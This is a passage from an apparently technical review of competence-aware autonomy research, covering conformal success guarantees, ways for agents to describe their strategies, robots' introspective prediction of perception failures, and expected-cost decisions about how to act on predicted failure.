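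Rare failures cause a further problem. In a simple example from Farid and colleagues, the predictor with the fewest errors never warns if at least 87.5% of runs succeed. They therefore also derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, but the tightness of these bounds depends on the number of failures in the training data. They acknowledge that a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time may need a very large number of training runs. Even the simplest check, running the policy and seeing no failures, takes about 3,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

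### Guarantees for each condition

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a 90% guarantee can hide differences between groups, just as a calibrated score can. If the delivery robot makes 90% of its trips by day, its bound could hold on every day trip, fail on every night trip, and still meet the guarantee.

Engineers can fix this by ranking day and night trips separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds for each group. Each group needs at least nine trips, and with exactly nine the bound is the worst of them. The 32 combinations of five yes-or-no conditions would therefore need at least 288 trips, even if the trips were spread evenly. As with calibration by group, someone also has to name the conditions first.

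Separate bounds also don't reveal causes. If the bound is lower at night, the reason may be darkness, or the robot may be carrying heavier loads then. The ranking argument uses only the order of the results, so it can't show which explanation is right.

No method can give a useful guarantee for every possible situation without further assumptions. Suppose engineers want a 90% bound that holds at every exact temperature, whatever the true relationship between temperature and delivery time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that achieves this must return a bound of minus infinity, which is useless, at least 90% of the time. No past trip took place at exactly tonight's temperature, so the data can't rule out unusual behavior there. To get a useful bound, engineers have to group temperatures into bands or assume that similar temperatures have similar effects.

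### Guarantees when things change

If a robot moves to the rainy city in December, its old trips and its new ones are no longer exchangeable. Weighted conformal prediction handles this with importance weighting, the method that corrected the camera model's accuracy estimate for the same city. Suppose 5 of the 99 old trips were at night, and half of the new ones will be. Each old night trip then gets a weight of about 10 and each old day trip about 0.5. By the usual measure, the effective sample size falls from 99 to about 19. Engineers also have to know the new share of night trips and, as usual with importance weighting, assume that day trips and night trips will each go as well as before.

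Old runs can also become unrepresentative when engineers change the policy. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reweights the calibration scores to correct for this, which can work only if the old policy sometimes chose the actions the new one prefers. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extends such guarantees to tasks without a fixed end, where the forecast is of an infinite sum of discounted rewards. No record contains the whole sum, so part of every score has to be an estimate.

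The steps within one run are not exchangeable either, because each depends on the one before. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) adapts the method to such data. The adapted method assumes that the process is stationary, so the probabilities of what follows a given state never change. A robot whose motors wear down would violate this assumption.

Another difficulty is that a safe route requires every step to go well. The crude solution is to divide the permitted failure rate among the steps. For a 90% guarantee over 20 steps, each step may fail only 0.5% of the time, and guaranteeing that takes at least 199 calibration runs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead gives each run a single score based on weighted errors at each step. This lowers the minimum to nine runs, but engineers need separate data to choose the weights.

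Online methods, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover, drop the assumption that the future resembles the past. In a simple version, engineers lower the robot's bound by 9 seconds after every trip that misses it and raise it by 1 second after every trip that meets it. The bound can stay roughly steady only if about one trip in ten misses it. This guarantees the average miss rate over many trips, but the robot may miss the bound many times in a row while it adjusts. The method also requires the result of every trip, so it suits a fleet with hundreds of deliveries a week far better than a drone that may not survive its first failure.

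## How can an agent describe the way it will behave?

A delivery robot can meet its deadline nine times in ten, as guaranteed, and still be hard to supervise. If it normally keeps to the pavement and one day cuts across a car park, the person watching can't tell whether it has found a shortcut or developed a fault, and may stop a good run or let a bad one continue. DARPA therefore wanted agents to report their strategy as well as their success rate. Allen, who led BAE's MindfuL project, argues that a high success forecast deserves less confidence if the strategy behind it looks random. One of her examples is a pursuer that approaches at a right angle to its target's path and then turns sharply toward the target. A human partner who knows this strategy can anticipate the turn.

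### Measures from the agent's own networks

SRI International, another of the program's contractors, developed interestingness analysis, which uses numbers that a learning agent already computes. An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has two networks, one that gives each possible action a probability and one that estimates V, the total reward still to come. SRI's method turns these outputs into scores between −1 and 1 at every step, each meant to draw a person's attention to something about the agent's competence. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) defined the first five scores in the table, and *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) added stochasticity and familiarity. DARPA paid for both studies.

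| Dimension | What it is meant to measure | How the program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How good the situation is, by the agent's own estimate | 2V − 1, with V first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Confidence | How strongly the agent favors particular actions | 1 − 2J, where J = −Σ p log p / log n for n actions with probabilities p |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the agent is nearing its goal or moving away from it | sin(arctan(100 × change in rescaled V per step)) |
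| Incongruity | How far events depart from the agent's estimate | Reward + γ × new V − previous V, divided by the range of rewards |
| Riskiness | How much depends on choosing the right action | 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest action probabilities |
| Stochasticity | How random the environment is | Average over actions of 1 − 4\|D − 0.5\|, where D is the spread of predicted returns |
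| Familiarity | How much experience the agent has of the situation | 1 − 2 × the average disagreement among several models' predictions of the next state |

Confidence here measures how strongly the agent favors some actions over others, not how likely it is to be right. With four actions, an agent that gives them equal probabilities scores −1. One that gives its favorite 70% and the others 10% each still scores −0.36. Incongruity is a little like the Surprise Index, but it responds to unexpected rewards and value estimates instead of unexpected observations.

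Two of the formulas don't quite measure what their names suggest. Riskiness should compare the best action with the worst, but the algorithm in the StarCraft study gives no value for each action, so the researchers compared the two highest action probabilities instead. An agent that is certain of its choice therefore gets the top score for both confidence and riskiness. Stochasticity is calculated from an index D that is 0 if one return is certain, about 0.5 if all returns are equally likely, and 1 if the probability is split between the two extremes. An even spread scores 1, but an action with equal chances of the best and worst possible returns, which an operator would probably want to be warned about, scores −1, the same as an action with a certain result.

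Familiarity accounts for the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which Acharya's world model did not. Engineers train several models on different random samples of the agent's experience. The models' predictions tend to be similar for situations common in the data and to differ for rare ones, though the models can also make the same wrong prediction.

### StarCraft II, Hopper and Breakout

The main test was a battle in StarCraft II. The agent had to destroy an enemy command center and could capture side buildings on the way to get reinforcements. One kind of building brought siege tanks, and another, the Starport, brought Banshees, aircraft that the defenders could not shoot down. In 1,000 battles, the agent destroyed the command center 36% of the time, lost all its units 25% of the time and ran out of time in the rest.

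Sequeira and colleagues then sorted the battles into seven groups using only the interestingness scores. In the three groups in which the agent won siege tanks, its average confidence was between −0.25 and −0.37, and in replays the units wandered about. In the main group with Banshees, its average confidence was 0.36, and it usually sent them straight to the command center. An operator could learn from this, but not from the 36% success rate, that the agent has a plan for aircraft and hardly any for tanks. Riskiness added almost nothing, since its average was within 0.13 of average confidence in every group. Incongruity was close to zero in every group.

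To explain the scores, the researchers trained decision trees to predict them from 529 features of the game and then computed Shapley values, as MindfuL did. In one battle, the agent's confidence in using its Banshees dropped suddenly around step 85. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command center while the ground units attacked enemy infantry, and the researchers concluded that the aircraft had been "forced" to help. That is plausible, but they could have tested it by replaying the battle without the infantry. Goal conduciveness and incongruity were too hard for the trees to predict because they depend on several steps. The accuracy for the other scores is probably overstated, because the researchers split the data by time step, which put many test steps right next to training steps from the same battle.

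The 2023 study added two simpler tasks. In one, Hopper, the agent controlled a simulated one-legged robot. It performed very well, but its average confidence was −0.8. Its confidence in controlling the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the joint makes little difference. Low confidence can therefore mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that its choice makes little difference. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using low confidence to decide when to ask a person for guidance, but the Hopper agent would have asked constantly when it didn't need help.

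In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall. In one group of 70 rounds, the agent cleared the bricks at both sides so that the ball bounced around above the wall and destroyed it from behind. All 70 rounds lasted 740 steps and had the same score, so they were probably one round repeated 70 times. They are good evidence that the agent can use this strategy, but weak evidence of how it plays when the ball takes a different path.

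### Grouping activations in a pursuit game

BAE's approach used the activity of the whole network instead of a few outputs. In Allen's pursuit game, an agent learned to chase a moving target, often a faster one, from noisy measurements of its position. It won by getting close enough to the target, and lost if the target got more than 1,200 meters away or if 500 one-second steps went by. (Allen's dissertation acknowledges the CAML contract, but the chapter on this analysis credits the program only with the later work on obstacle recognition.)

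The network had 18 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and two outputs, which set the change in heading and the acceleration. Allen recorded the activations of the 702 hidden and output units at every step, or 351,000 numbers for a full-length game. She compressed each game to two numbers with UMAP, the method she later used on the obstacle classifier, and sorted the games into 13 groups. She then looked at the paths and gave many of the groups names, such as "head-on approaches" and "L-shaped maneuvers". Those two groups contained only wins, as did a third with many jagged paths.

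The all-win groups are less impressive than they seem, because Allen considered between 9 and 14 groups and chose 13, the number that separated wins from losses most cleanly. The network's inputs also include estimates of both players' positions, so its activations reflect how close the players are throughout the game, including at the end. Sorting complete games by their activations therefore partly sorts them by result. One group's name, "Large distance traveled, no capture", describes a result rather than a strategy.

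The positions also affect another of Allen's conclusions. When she compressed only the actions, wins and losses overlapped more, which she took as evidence that a machine's "thought processes" reveal more than its actions. But the activations contain information about positions, which the actions lack. A fairer test would have compared the activations with the actions and positions together, which anyone can record without access to the network.

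Allen also proposed a measure of "commitment", based on the idea that a machine that wavers between strategies will do worse. For each unit n, she computed the Shannon entropy of its outputs over the game and added up the results:

commitment = Σ_n Σ_t P(x_tn) log P(x_tn)

Here x_tn is the output of unit n at step t. The sum is the negative of the total entropy, so a value closer to zero means more commitment. Every game with commitment above −342 was a win, and commitment was significantly higher in wins than in either type of loss.

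However, the software function that Allen used rescales each unit's outputs so that they add up to 1 over the game. A unit with a constant output has the highest possible entropy, log T in a game of T steps, while a unit that is active for a single step has an entropy of zero. The measure therefore counts steady activity as wavering. It also depends on the length of the game. Suppose that 60 units are constantly active and the rest are silent. Commitment is −276 in a game of 100 steps and −373 in one of 500. A game lost on time always lasts 500 steps, while a capture can come early, so some of the difference in commitment between wins and losses may be due only to game length.

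The threshold of −342 is weak evidence, because it is the highest commitment in any lost game. Any measure has a threshold with only wins above it, as long as a win has the highest score. A better test is how many of the wins fall above the threshold, and the agent had low commitment in one group of games with jagged paths, though it won all of them. In another group it had high commitment but often lost, because it ran in a straight line after targets it had no chance of catching.

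Most importantly, Allen calculated commitment after each game, when an operator would already know who won. Allen acknowledges that a supervisor would need a separate predictor to estimate commitment during the game.

### Strategies as formulas

DARPA gave the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly" as an example of a strategy. Linear temporal logic is a precise language for such rules about events over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G means "at every step", F "at some step", X "at the next step" and U "until". The driving rule becomes G(dirt road ⇒ slow), or "at every step, if the car is on a dirt road, it is driving slowly". A program can check whether a recorded run satisfies such a formula and search for formulas that fit many runs.

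Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, did this for StarCraft II battles like those in SRI's interestingness study, under the same DARPA contract. They recorded 1,000 battles each from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, an agent that acted at random, and an "expert" that followed six rules the researchers had written. They described every step by 51 features, such as whether the agent had aircraft, and sorted the battles of the expert and of the learned agent into four groups each. For each group, a program filled in two templates, one linking a condition to the action that follows it and the other linking an action to the goal it leads to. The templates allow exceptions (an action might have to occur in only 90% of the steps, for example) because a learned agent rarely does anything every time.

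The program scores a formula by comparing p, the share of the group's battles in which it is true, with q, its share of the random agent's battles:

score = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), if p is at least q

This removes formulas that describe the game and not the agent. A formula that is true of 72% of the agent's battles and 54% of the random agent's scores only 0.07, while one with shares of 100% and 5% scores about 3. One of the highest-scoring formulas for the expert was

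F(has aircraft AND X(G[0,60](aircraft target the command center)))

In words, the formula is "at some point the agent has aircraft, and from the next step its aircraft target the command center for 60 steps." This was true of all 207 battles in its group and of almost none of the random agent's. It also matches one of the expert's rules, to attack the command center with Banshees alone if there are any. The researchers had written the expert's rules, so they could compare the formulas with the true strategy, which is impossible for a learned agent. The formulas matched it well, though the researchers had chosen the features partly with the expert's rules in mind.

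The formula is weaker than DARPA's rule. It begins with "at some point", so an agent that attacks at its first opportunity and ignores the next five would satisfy it. An operator would rather know what the agent does every time it has aircraft.

In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) also worked under a DARPA contract and used policies from the CAML program. Their two programs search for the formula itself, without templates. One allows a set share of errors. The other needs examples of the behavior but no counterexamples, and it looks for the most specific formula of a given size because the formula "true" fits any set of examples.

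In one experiment, a program searched for formulas to distinguish 150 runs in which a robot pushed objects using one strategy from 150 in which it used others. In 37 seconds it found a short formula that misclassified 58 of the 300 runs. A slightly longer one misclassified 47 but took 38 minutes to find. The longer formula includes the condition s₅ > 0.003, which an operator can't interpret without knowing what the fifth variable is.

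A formula for a drone was easier to read. "Either the UAV always glides, or it never glides" summarizes 10,000 recorded flights. It came from one of three groups of flights that turned out not to be separable, so it describes the drone's flights in general rather than one particular strategy. It also doesn't indicate whether the drone will glide on its next flight.

Raytheon BBN planned to keep a record instead of searching for formulas. In a 2020 announcement, Raytheon said the system would explain itself by recording the conditions and strategies behind its successes, and would report which situations suit each strategy. The record also has to include failures. If a car has finished 46 trips by driving slowly on dirt, an operator can't work out its success rate without knowing how many such trips it failed to finish.

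### Predicting new cases

All of these descriptions come from finished runs. The formula about aircraft is true of every battle in its group, but a battle belongs to that group only if the agent captures a Starport. So the operator can't tell before a battle which of the four groups of formulas will apply.

In Allen's pursuit game, the initial angle, the distance and the target's top speed were all related to the strategy groups, so engineers could train a model to predict the likely strategy from these three conditions at the start. Her later system made similar predictions for obstacle images.

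Sequeira and colleagues set aside 10% of their battles for evaluation but report no separate results for them. Those results matter because the condition template alone has at least 78,000 possible versions (50 conditions, 26 actions, 15 durations and 4 success rates), so some will fit a group by luck.

Their results also show how easily a person can find a convincing story in a formula. The learned agent's battles fell into groups of 535, 158, 2 and 205. In the table of formulas, the rows for the group of 2 include shares such as 0.96 and 0.85, which are impossible with two battles, while the rows for the group of 205 contain only shares of 0.50 and 1.00, as two battles would produce. The two sets of rows are almost certainly swapped. Yet the paper interprets the formulas listed for the group of 205 as a strategy of destroying a side building and then approaching the command center, and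 finds this consistent with how those battles went.

A stricter test is to change one condition and check whether the agent's behavior changes as the formula predicts. Researchers could run the same battle with and without a Starport, keeping everything else the same. If the behavior doesn't change as predicted, the formula may include a condition that merely accompanies the real cause. This test is easier in a game than with a drone, because engineers can't repeat the weather.

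Even a description that passes these tests applies only to conditions like those the engineers tested it in. Familiarity could indicate when to stop relying on the description, since the models should start to disagree as the situation becomes stranger. But Sequeira and Gervasio computed familiarity only for Hopper, in the simulated environment where it had trained, and the score averaged close to 1. Whether the score drops in conditions that make the agent behave differently still needs to be tested.

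## How does a robot learn to predict its own perception failures?

Unlike an agent that plays StarCraft II, which gets an exact account of the battle from the game, a robot has to work out its surroundings from cameras and other sensors, and many of its failures begin there. If it mistakes a reflection in a puddle for a hole in the ground, its planner will make an unnecessary detour. Introspective perception pairs the robot's perception system with a second learned model, which gets the same images and learns to predict where the perception system will be wrong. The idea is older than CAML, and UT Austin brought it into the program.

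### Judging the image instead of the answer

In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), Zhang, Wang and colleagues predicted a vision system's errors from the image alone, without using the system's confidence score. They ran an existing vision system on images with known answers and recorded its accuracy on each one. Then they trained a second program, ALERT, to predict that accuracy from general features such as color, texture and lines. They used the same method for a system that labels each pixel as tree, grass or building, one that estimates a camera's orientation, and one that predicts how memorable a photograph is. With images from a ground robot, ALERT picked out frames with strong shadows or bad exposure. Because ALERT needs only the image, it can reject a frame before the robot analyzes it.

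Zhang and colleagues argue that the data used to predict a vision system's errors can't always be used to fix the system. Some vision systems don't learn, so there is nothing to retrain. Others have an enormous number of possible outputs, such as all the ways of labeling the pixels in an image, and knowing that one output is wrong reveals little about which one is right. Ordinary training also rewards correct labels, not confidence that tracks the chance of error. The case for fixing the vision system instead is strongest for yes-or-no questions, where knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. For these, they say, ALERT may only be able to find images that can't settle the question, such as a gray-scale photograph when the question is whether something is red.

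In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) tested failure prediction on a drone flying through a forest. The drone estimated depth from a single forward camera, and a planner checked 78 possible paths, each five meters long, for collisions. A second model used the current image and the motion between recent frames to score, from 0 to 1, how unreliable the perception system was likely to be. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone dropped its plan and moved up, down or sideways without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the score fell.

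To create training labels, the team flew the drone with a stereo camera pair beside its single camera and treated the stereo depth as the truth. Each frame's label was the share of paths that the single-camera system had classified correctly. The team collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and held back 10,000 for testing in continuous sequences, so that most test frames had no near-identical neighbors in the training data.

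When they ranked frames by predicted reliability, the frames at the top had lower depth errors than those picked by the depth estimator's own variance. With a poor depth estimator, the variance did hardly better than chance. In flight, the drone covered more than 1,000 meters on average before the pilot had to step in, which is about 11 minutes at its speed of 1.5 meters per second, and did significantly better than without introspection. Some of that gain belongs to the escape maneuvers, which the team designed by hand for failures it already knew about. The drone also flagged open ground, a kind of scene it had not met in training. That might have been a good warning or a false alarm, because the team had no true depth data from these flights. (The Office of Naval Research funded this work.)

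### Labels without people

The stereo pair saved Daftry's team from labeling hours of video by hand. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, turned this trick into a general theory with two sources of labels. The first is another sensor:

error ≈ estimate from the ordinary cameras − estimate from a better sensor

The better sensor can be expensive, because only a few robots in a fleet need to carry it. A slow program can also be used instead, because the labeling happens after the drive.

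The second source is the robot's own movement:

error ≈ first estimate − estimate after more views, converted to the same viewpoint

A robot that drives past a lamp post sees it from many positions, so its later estimate of where the post stands is usually better than its first.

The second model then learns the distribution of errors for a given input. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure MindfuL used to compare images) between the predicted and recorded errors. If the errors fall into a few classes, this amounts to minimizing the −log p penalty used to train ordinary classifiers. The method doesn't use the inner workings of the perception system, so it works with both learned and geometry-based systems.

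### Predicting false and missed obstacles

The first source of labels comes from *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019), which appeared before DARPA had awarded any CAML contract. The paper's small wheeled robot detects obstacles with two side-by-side cameras. To check a spot in front of the robot, the software calculates where that spot should appear in each camera's image. If the two small areas of image match, the software registers a surface there. This test can fail on a blank wall, which has no texture to match, or on a shiny floor, where the reflection looks like something below the floor.

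During training, the robot also carried a Kinect, a cheap depth camera. For each point on a grid on the ground ahead, the software checked whether the stereo system and the Kinect each detected an obstacle within 10 centimeters. Comparing the two results gave one of four labels: an obstacle correctly found, free ground correctly found, a false obstacle or a missed obstacle. The software then cut a 100 × 100 pixel patch around the point from the left camera's image, and a neural network learned to predict the label from the patch alone. Without the right camera's image, the network couldn't repeat the stereo calculation, so it had to learn what troublesome surfaces look like.

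The robot drove more than 1.4 kilometers through several buildings and over asphalt, concrete and tile, both dry and wet, which gave about 6 million patches. On test drives, the network's accuracy, averaged over the four classes, was about 90%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers estimated the network's uncertainty by running it 20 times on each patch with dropout. When they excluded the 30% of patches with the most uncertain predictions, accuracy rose above 96%.

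The average gives the rare failures as much weight as the common successes, which makes it a fairer test than MindfuL's 68%. But it also rewards the network for telling an obstacle from empty floor, which isn't failure prediction, and it doesn't show what share of the warnings were right. The test drives covered the same types of terrain as the training drives, so they don't show how well the network would predict failures in new places.

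Rabiee and Biswas also sorted the predicted failures into two groups and looked at sample patches. One group showed reflections and glare, and the other showed the dark strip where a wall meets the floor. Nobody had specified either condition in advance, so this is a small example of the self-discovered conditions that DARPA wanted in a competence memory. They then trained the network on a different stereo program. In the one scene they show, the network correctly predicted that both programs would fail on a reflection and that only the original one would miss a blank wall.

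Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the robot could collect outdoor labels only when there wasn't much sun. The network therefore had little chance to learn from glare in bright sunshine.

### Finding unreliable landmarks

A robot can also lose track of where it is. Many robots use visual simultaneous localization and mapping (V-SLAM), in which software builds a map of landmarks from camera images and estimates the robot's position in it. The landmarks are corner-like points. The popular program ORB-SLAM finds them with ORB, the method MindfuL used for its visual words. The software uses its estimates of where a landmark and the camera are to calculate where the landmark should appear in the image. The reprojection error is the distance between that predicted point and the point where the landmark appears. The software chooses the positions and map that minimize the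 total penalty for these errors.

Standard programs wrongly assume that the errors of all landmarks follow the same distribution. A corner on the edge of the robot's own shadow looks sharp, but it moves with the robot, so it will distort the position estimate. In *IV-SLAM*, Rabiee and Biswas (2020) trained a network to recognize such landmarks. The paper came out two months after UT Austin announced its CAML project. It acknowledges a DARPA contract, as does the 2023 theory paper.

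The training has five steps:

1. ORB-SLAM processes recorded drives.
2. A second program, using a laser scanner, estimates the robot's position, and the researchers drop every frame in which the two estimates differ too much.
3. For each landmark in the remaining frames, software computes the reprojection error.
4. A statistical method fills in the values between landmarks, so that every pixel gets a cost between 0 (reliable) and 1 (unreliable).
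5. The network learns to predict this cost image from the camera image, by minimizing the mean squared error. Areas where the filled-in values are too uncertain don't count.

In use, the software takes fewer landmarks from high-cost areas. It also changes the penalty for a landmark's reprojection error e, according to its predicted cost c:

L(e) = e² if e ≤ δ, and 2δe − δ² if e > δ

δ = δ_max × (1 − c)/(1 + c)

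Here δ_max is a constant. (The paper's printed formula compares δ with e² instead of e, which would make the penalty jump.) Suppose δ_max is 3 and a landmark is 6 units from where it should be. The penalty is 27 if the cost is 0, 11 if it is 0.5, and 0 if it is 1. With a cost of 1, a landmark on a shadow can be far off without pulling the estimated position toward it.

| Test data | Distance between tracking failures: ORB-SLAM | With introspection | Position error: ORB-SLAM | With introspection |
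|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on a campus | 357 m | 621 m | 9.20% | 5.85% |
| Simulated car in a city | 313 m | 450 m | 18.20% | 12.25% |
| EuRoC (public drone recordings) | one failure | one failure | 5.64% | 4.74% |
| KITTI (public driving recordings) | no failures | no failures | 0.77% | 0.77% |

Introspection made no difference to the position error on KITTI, which has few difficult scenes. On EuRoC, one of the 11 recordings accounted for about 70% of the improvement, and the error rose slightly in four. The gains were largest on the researchers' own recordings, which they made to include shadows, glare and reflections.

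The campus result, a 74% increase in the distance between failures, comes from little data. The robot drove a little over 7 kilometers, including the training drives. Even if all of that had been test data, the averages would imply about 11 failures for one program and 20 for the other, and two equally good programs would differ by at least that much by chance about 15% of the time. The simulated car covered more than 60 kilometers, so its smaller 44% increase is probably better evidence.

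On two of the simulated routes, introspection led to more tracking failures. The car was turning fast, so consecutive images had few landmarks in common. The software rejected the unreliable landmarks on the asphalt and found nothing to replace them. Plain ORB-SLAM kept them and continued tracking, with large errors. Correct warnings about individual landmarks can therefore hurt the system when it has no better landmarks to use.

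Rabiee and Biswas argue that labels from movement make extra sensors unnecessary, but this system still needed a laser scanner in step 2. That step also removes the frames where ORB-SLAM did worst, so the network learns mostly from small errors. They defend this on the grounds that disasters are rare and often build up from small errors. For example, a moving shadow causes large reprojection errors in many frames where the robot still has enough good landmarks to keep its position. The network can learn from those frames to recognize the shadow in the rare frame where it covers most of the landmarks.

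### The network's own uncertainty, and a new neighborhood

When a perception system is a neural network, engineers can more simply use the network's own uncertainty to predict its failures. In the 2023 paper, Rabiee and Biswas tested this approach on GA-Net, a network that uses images from two cameras to estimate the depth of every pixel. They counted an estimate as a failure if it was off by more than a meter.

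They compared introspection with an ensemble of three GA-Nets and with dropout, which ran a single GA-Net three times. The ensemble and dropout both treat disagreement among the three estimates as a sign of likely error. If the estimates for a pixel are 9, 10 and 11 meters, and each has an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 meters, the combined standard deviation is 0.96 meters, and the estimated chance of an error above one meter is about 30%. If all three estimates are 10 meters, the estimated chance is about 5%, even if the true distance is 20 meters.

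The researchers trained all the methods in a simulated city, then tested them on new routes there and in a simulated residential neighborhood that neither GA-Net nor the second model had encountered. The paper reports average precision and recall, which obscure the detection rates. Each figure must average one rate for failures and one for correct pixels, because a method that flags almost nothing has a recall of 0.50. Separate rates calculated on this basis reproduce the paper's third measure, the F1 score. The same calculation puts failures at about 2.5% of pixels in the city and 4.7% in the neighborhood.

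| Method | Place | Failures caught | Correct pixels flagged | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Same city | 80% | 5.4% | 27% |
| Ensemble | Same city | 74% | 3.8% | 34% |
| Dropout | Same city | 67% | 7.4% | 19% |
| Introspection | New neighborhood | 74% | 11.3% | 25% |
| Ensemble | New neighborhood | 72% | 6.3% | 36% |
| Dropout | New neighborhood | 72% | 9.3% | 28% |

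These numbers are relevant to the main objection to introspective perception, which is that the second model also learns from the same kind of images and so may fail where the first one does. Rabiee and Biswas reply that the second model has an easier task. If an image is too dark to judge depth, GA-Net can't estimate depth correctly, but a second model only has to detect that the image is dark.

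I think this reply is right about poor images but doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. When a robot meets its first glass door, the image may be clear, but neither model has learned that glass is a problem. Rabiee and Biswas concede that their model is prone to errors on inputs unlike its training data. They keep such inputs rare by collecting labels wherever the robots work, but this helps only from the second visit on, and only if labels are available there. Engineers also have to retrain or at least adjust the second model whenever they update the first.

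In the new neighborhood, the introspection model still caught about three in four failures, so much of what it had learned transferred. But its false alarm rate, the share of correct pixels it flagged, doubled, while the ensemble's rose by about two thirds. The gap between the share of failures caught and the false alarm rate was wider for introspection than for the ensemble in the city (74 points against 71), but narrower in the neighborhood (63 against 65). These differences are small, and each figure depends on one threshold. The neighborhood was also a mild test of a new place, because it came from the same simulator as the city, with the same cameras.

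The paper describes the results more favorably because introspection had the best negative log-likelihood score in both places. This score measures how well the predicted errors fit the actual ones. The printed scores are below zero, which is impossible for the negative logarithm of a probability, so they must come from probability densities or some other formula. This makes them hard to interpret.

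The researchers also trained three introspection models and averaged their predictions, to see whether an ensemble could make up for a single model's uncertainty. In the neighborhood, the ensemble raised the share of failures caught to 79%, but it also raised the share of correct pixels flagged to 13%.

The ensemble's good results depended on tuning the assumed spread with labeled data. Without tuning, it caught about 15% of failures in the city and almost none in the neighborhood. More than three networks might have done better, but each one adds computing time and memory. The three took 245 milliseconds per image pair and 222 megabytes of memory, against 17 milliseconds and 17 megabytes for the introspection model. The ensemble's time already includes running GA-Net, while the introspection model needs a separate run of about 82 milliseconds, which brings its total to roughly 99.

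### Geometry, novelty and cross-checks

Perception software that relies on geometry often has a formula for its uncertainty, the Cramér–Rao lower bound. The bound gives the smallest spread an estimate could have with a given amount of sensor noise, but assumes that the software has matched every landmark correctly. A wrong match doesn't raise the bound, so the software can report very low uncertainty for a wrong position.

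Novelty detectors look for inputs unlike the training data. One common type compresses an image, reconstructs it and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of something new. It can catch unfamiliar scenes that introspection may miss, but not familiar scenes that are hard to interpret, such as the shadowed side of a building. Hand-written checks detect even fewer kinds of problem. For example, a measure of how much detail an image contains will flag blur and blank walls, but not the crisp corner of a moving shadow.

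A robot can also compare its modules with each other as it drives. Rabiee and Biswas describe a self-driving car method by Ramanagopal and colleagues that looks for objects the software finds in one camera's image but not in the other's. The method needs no depth sensor, but it catches a missed object only if the software finds that object in one of the two images. Engineers can also write formal rules for the output, for instance that a detected car may not vanish from one frame to the next, and have a program check them. Such rules are easy to understand and need no examples of failure, but they are hard to write for complex perception systems.

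Such comparisons all miss consistent errors. For example, both of a robot's cameras see the same reflection in a puddle, so their images agree that there is a hole in the ground. IVOA can warn about this error because its network learned to recognize the kinds of images where a depth camera disagreed during training. Robots without a depth camera can then use the trained network, though a direct comparison is usually better if the depth camera is still on board. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022), a robot also uses such warnings to choose its route.

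### Robots without a separate perception system

Many newer robots have no depth estimate or map to check. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and directly produces arm movements. Researchers can label only the whole run as a success or failure, so the second model has to predict whether the task will fail.

FAIL-Detect, a 2025 detector by Xu and colleagues that was not part of CAML, learns only from successful runs, so engineers don't have to collect failures, which are varied and can be expensive. At each step it condenses the policy's inputs and outputs into a single number that tends to rise when the situation is unlike those runs, and it sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. Like other novelty detectors, it could raise an alarm over a strange but harmless tablecloth, and it might miss a clumsy grip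 in a familiar scene.

SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, learns from both successful and failed runs. Unlike ALERT, it relies on the internal activations of the robot's policy. The researchers found that these activations contain signs of success and failure that are similar across tasks, so they tested SAFE on tasks that were missing from its training. This addresses the transfer objection more directly than most earlier work, though a new task in a familiar laboratory is easier than a new place. A detector that uses the policy's activations can also miss what the policy misses. For example, if the activations are the same for an empty cup and a full one, the detector can't predict that the full one will spill.

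Detection rates for such systems mean little without the false alarm rate per run and the warning time. Small error rates per step add up over a run. If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly raises the alarm at 1% of steps will interrupt 63% of successful 100-step runs. Warning time matters because a detector that reports every dropped cup, but only as it hits the floor, is no use. For Farid's drone, a warning less than ten camera frames ahead was too late.

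## What should a robot do when it expects to fail?

Even an accurate early warning is useful only if the robot can change what it does. If a delivery robot's perception model predicts trouble in a glass-walled corridor, the robot could take another route, slow down, change its method (for instance, by using a laser scanner instead of cameras), hand control to a person, ask a question or refuse the job. Each option has drawbacks, which have to be weighed against those of failing.

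### The expected-cost rule

The standard rule is to choose the option a with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a = cost of doing a + Σ_f P(f | a) × cost of f

Here f stands for each possible failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure uses up 60 minutes of staff time. The corridor takes 4 minutes, and the robot fails there with probability p. Driving slowly takes 7 minutes and cuts that probability to p/3. A detour takes 10 minutes and fails 1% of the time. Having a person steer the robot remotely takes 15 minutes and always works, and refusing the job counts as 30 minutes lost.

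| Option | Cost if p = 3% | Cost if p = 12% | Cost if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 5.8 | 11.2 | 22.0 |
| Slow down | 7.6 | 9.4 | 13.0 |
| Take the detour | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Hand over | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Refuse | 30 | 30 | 30 |

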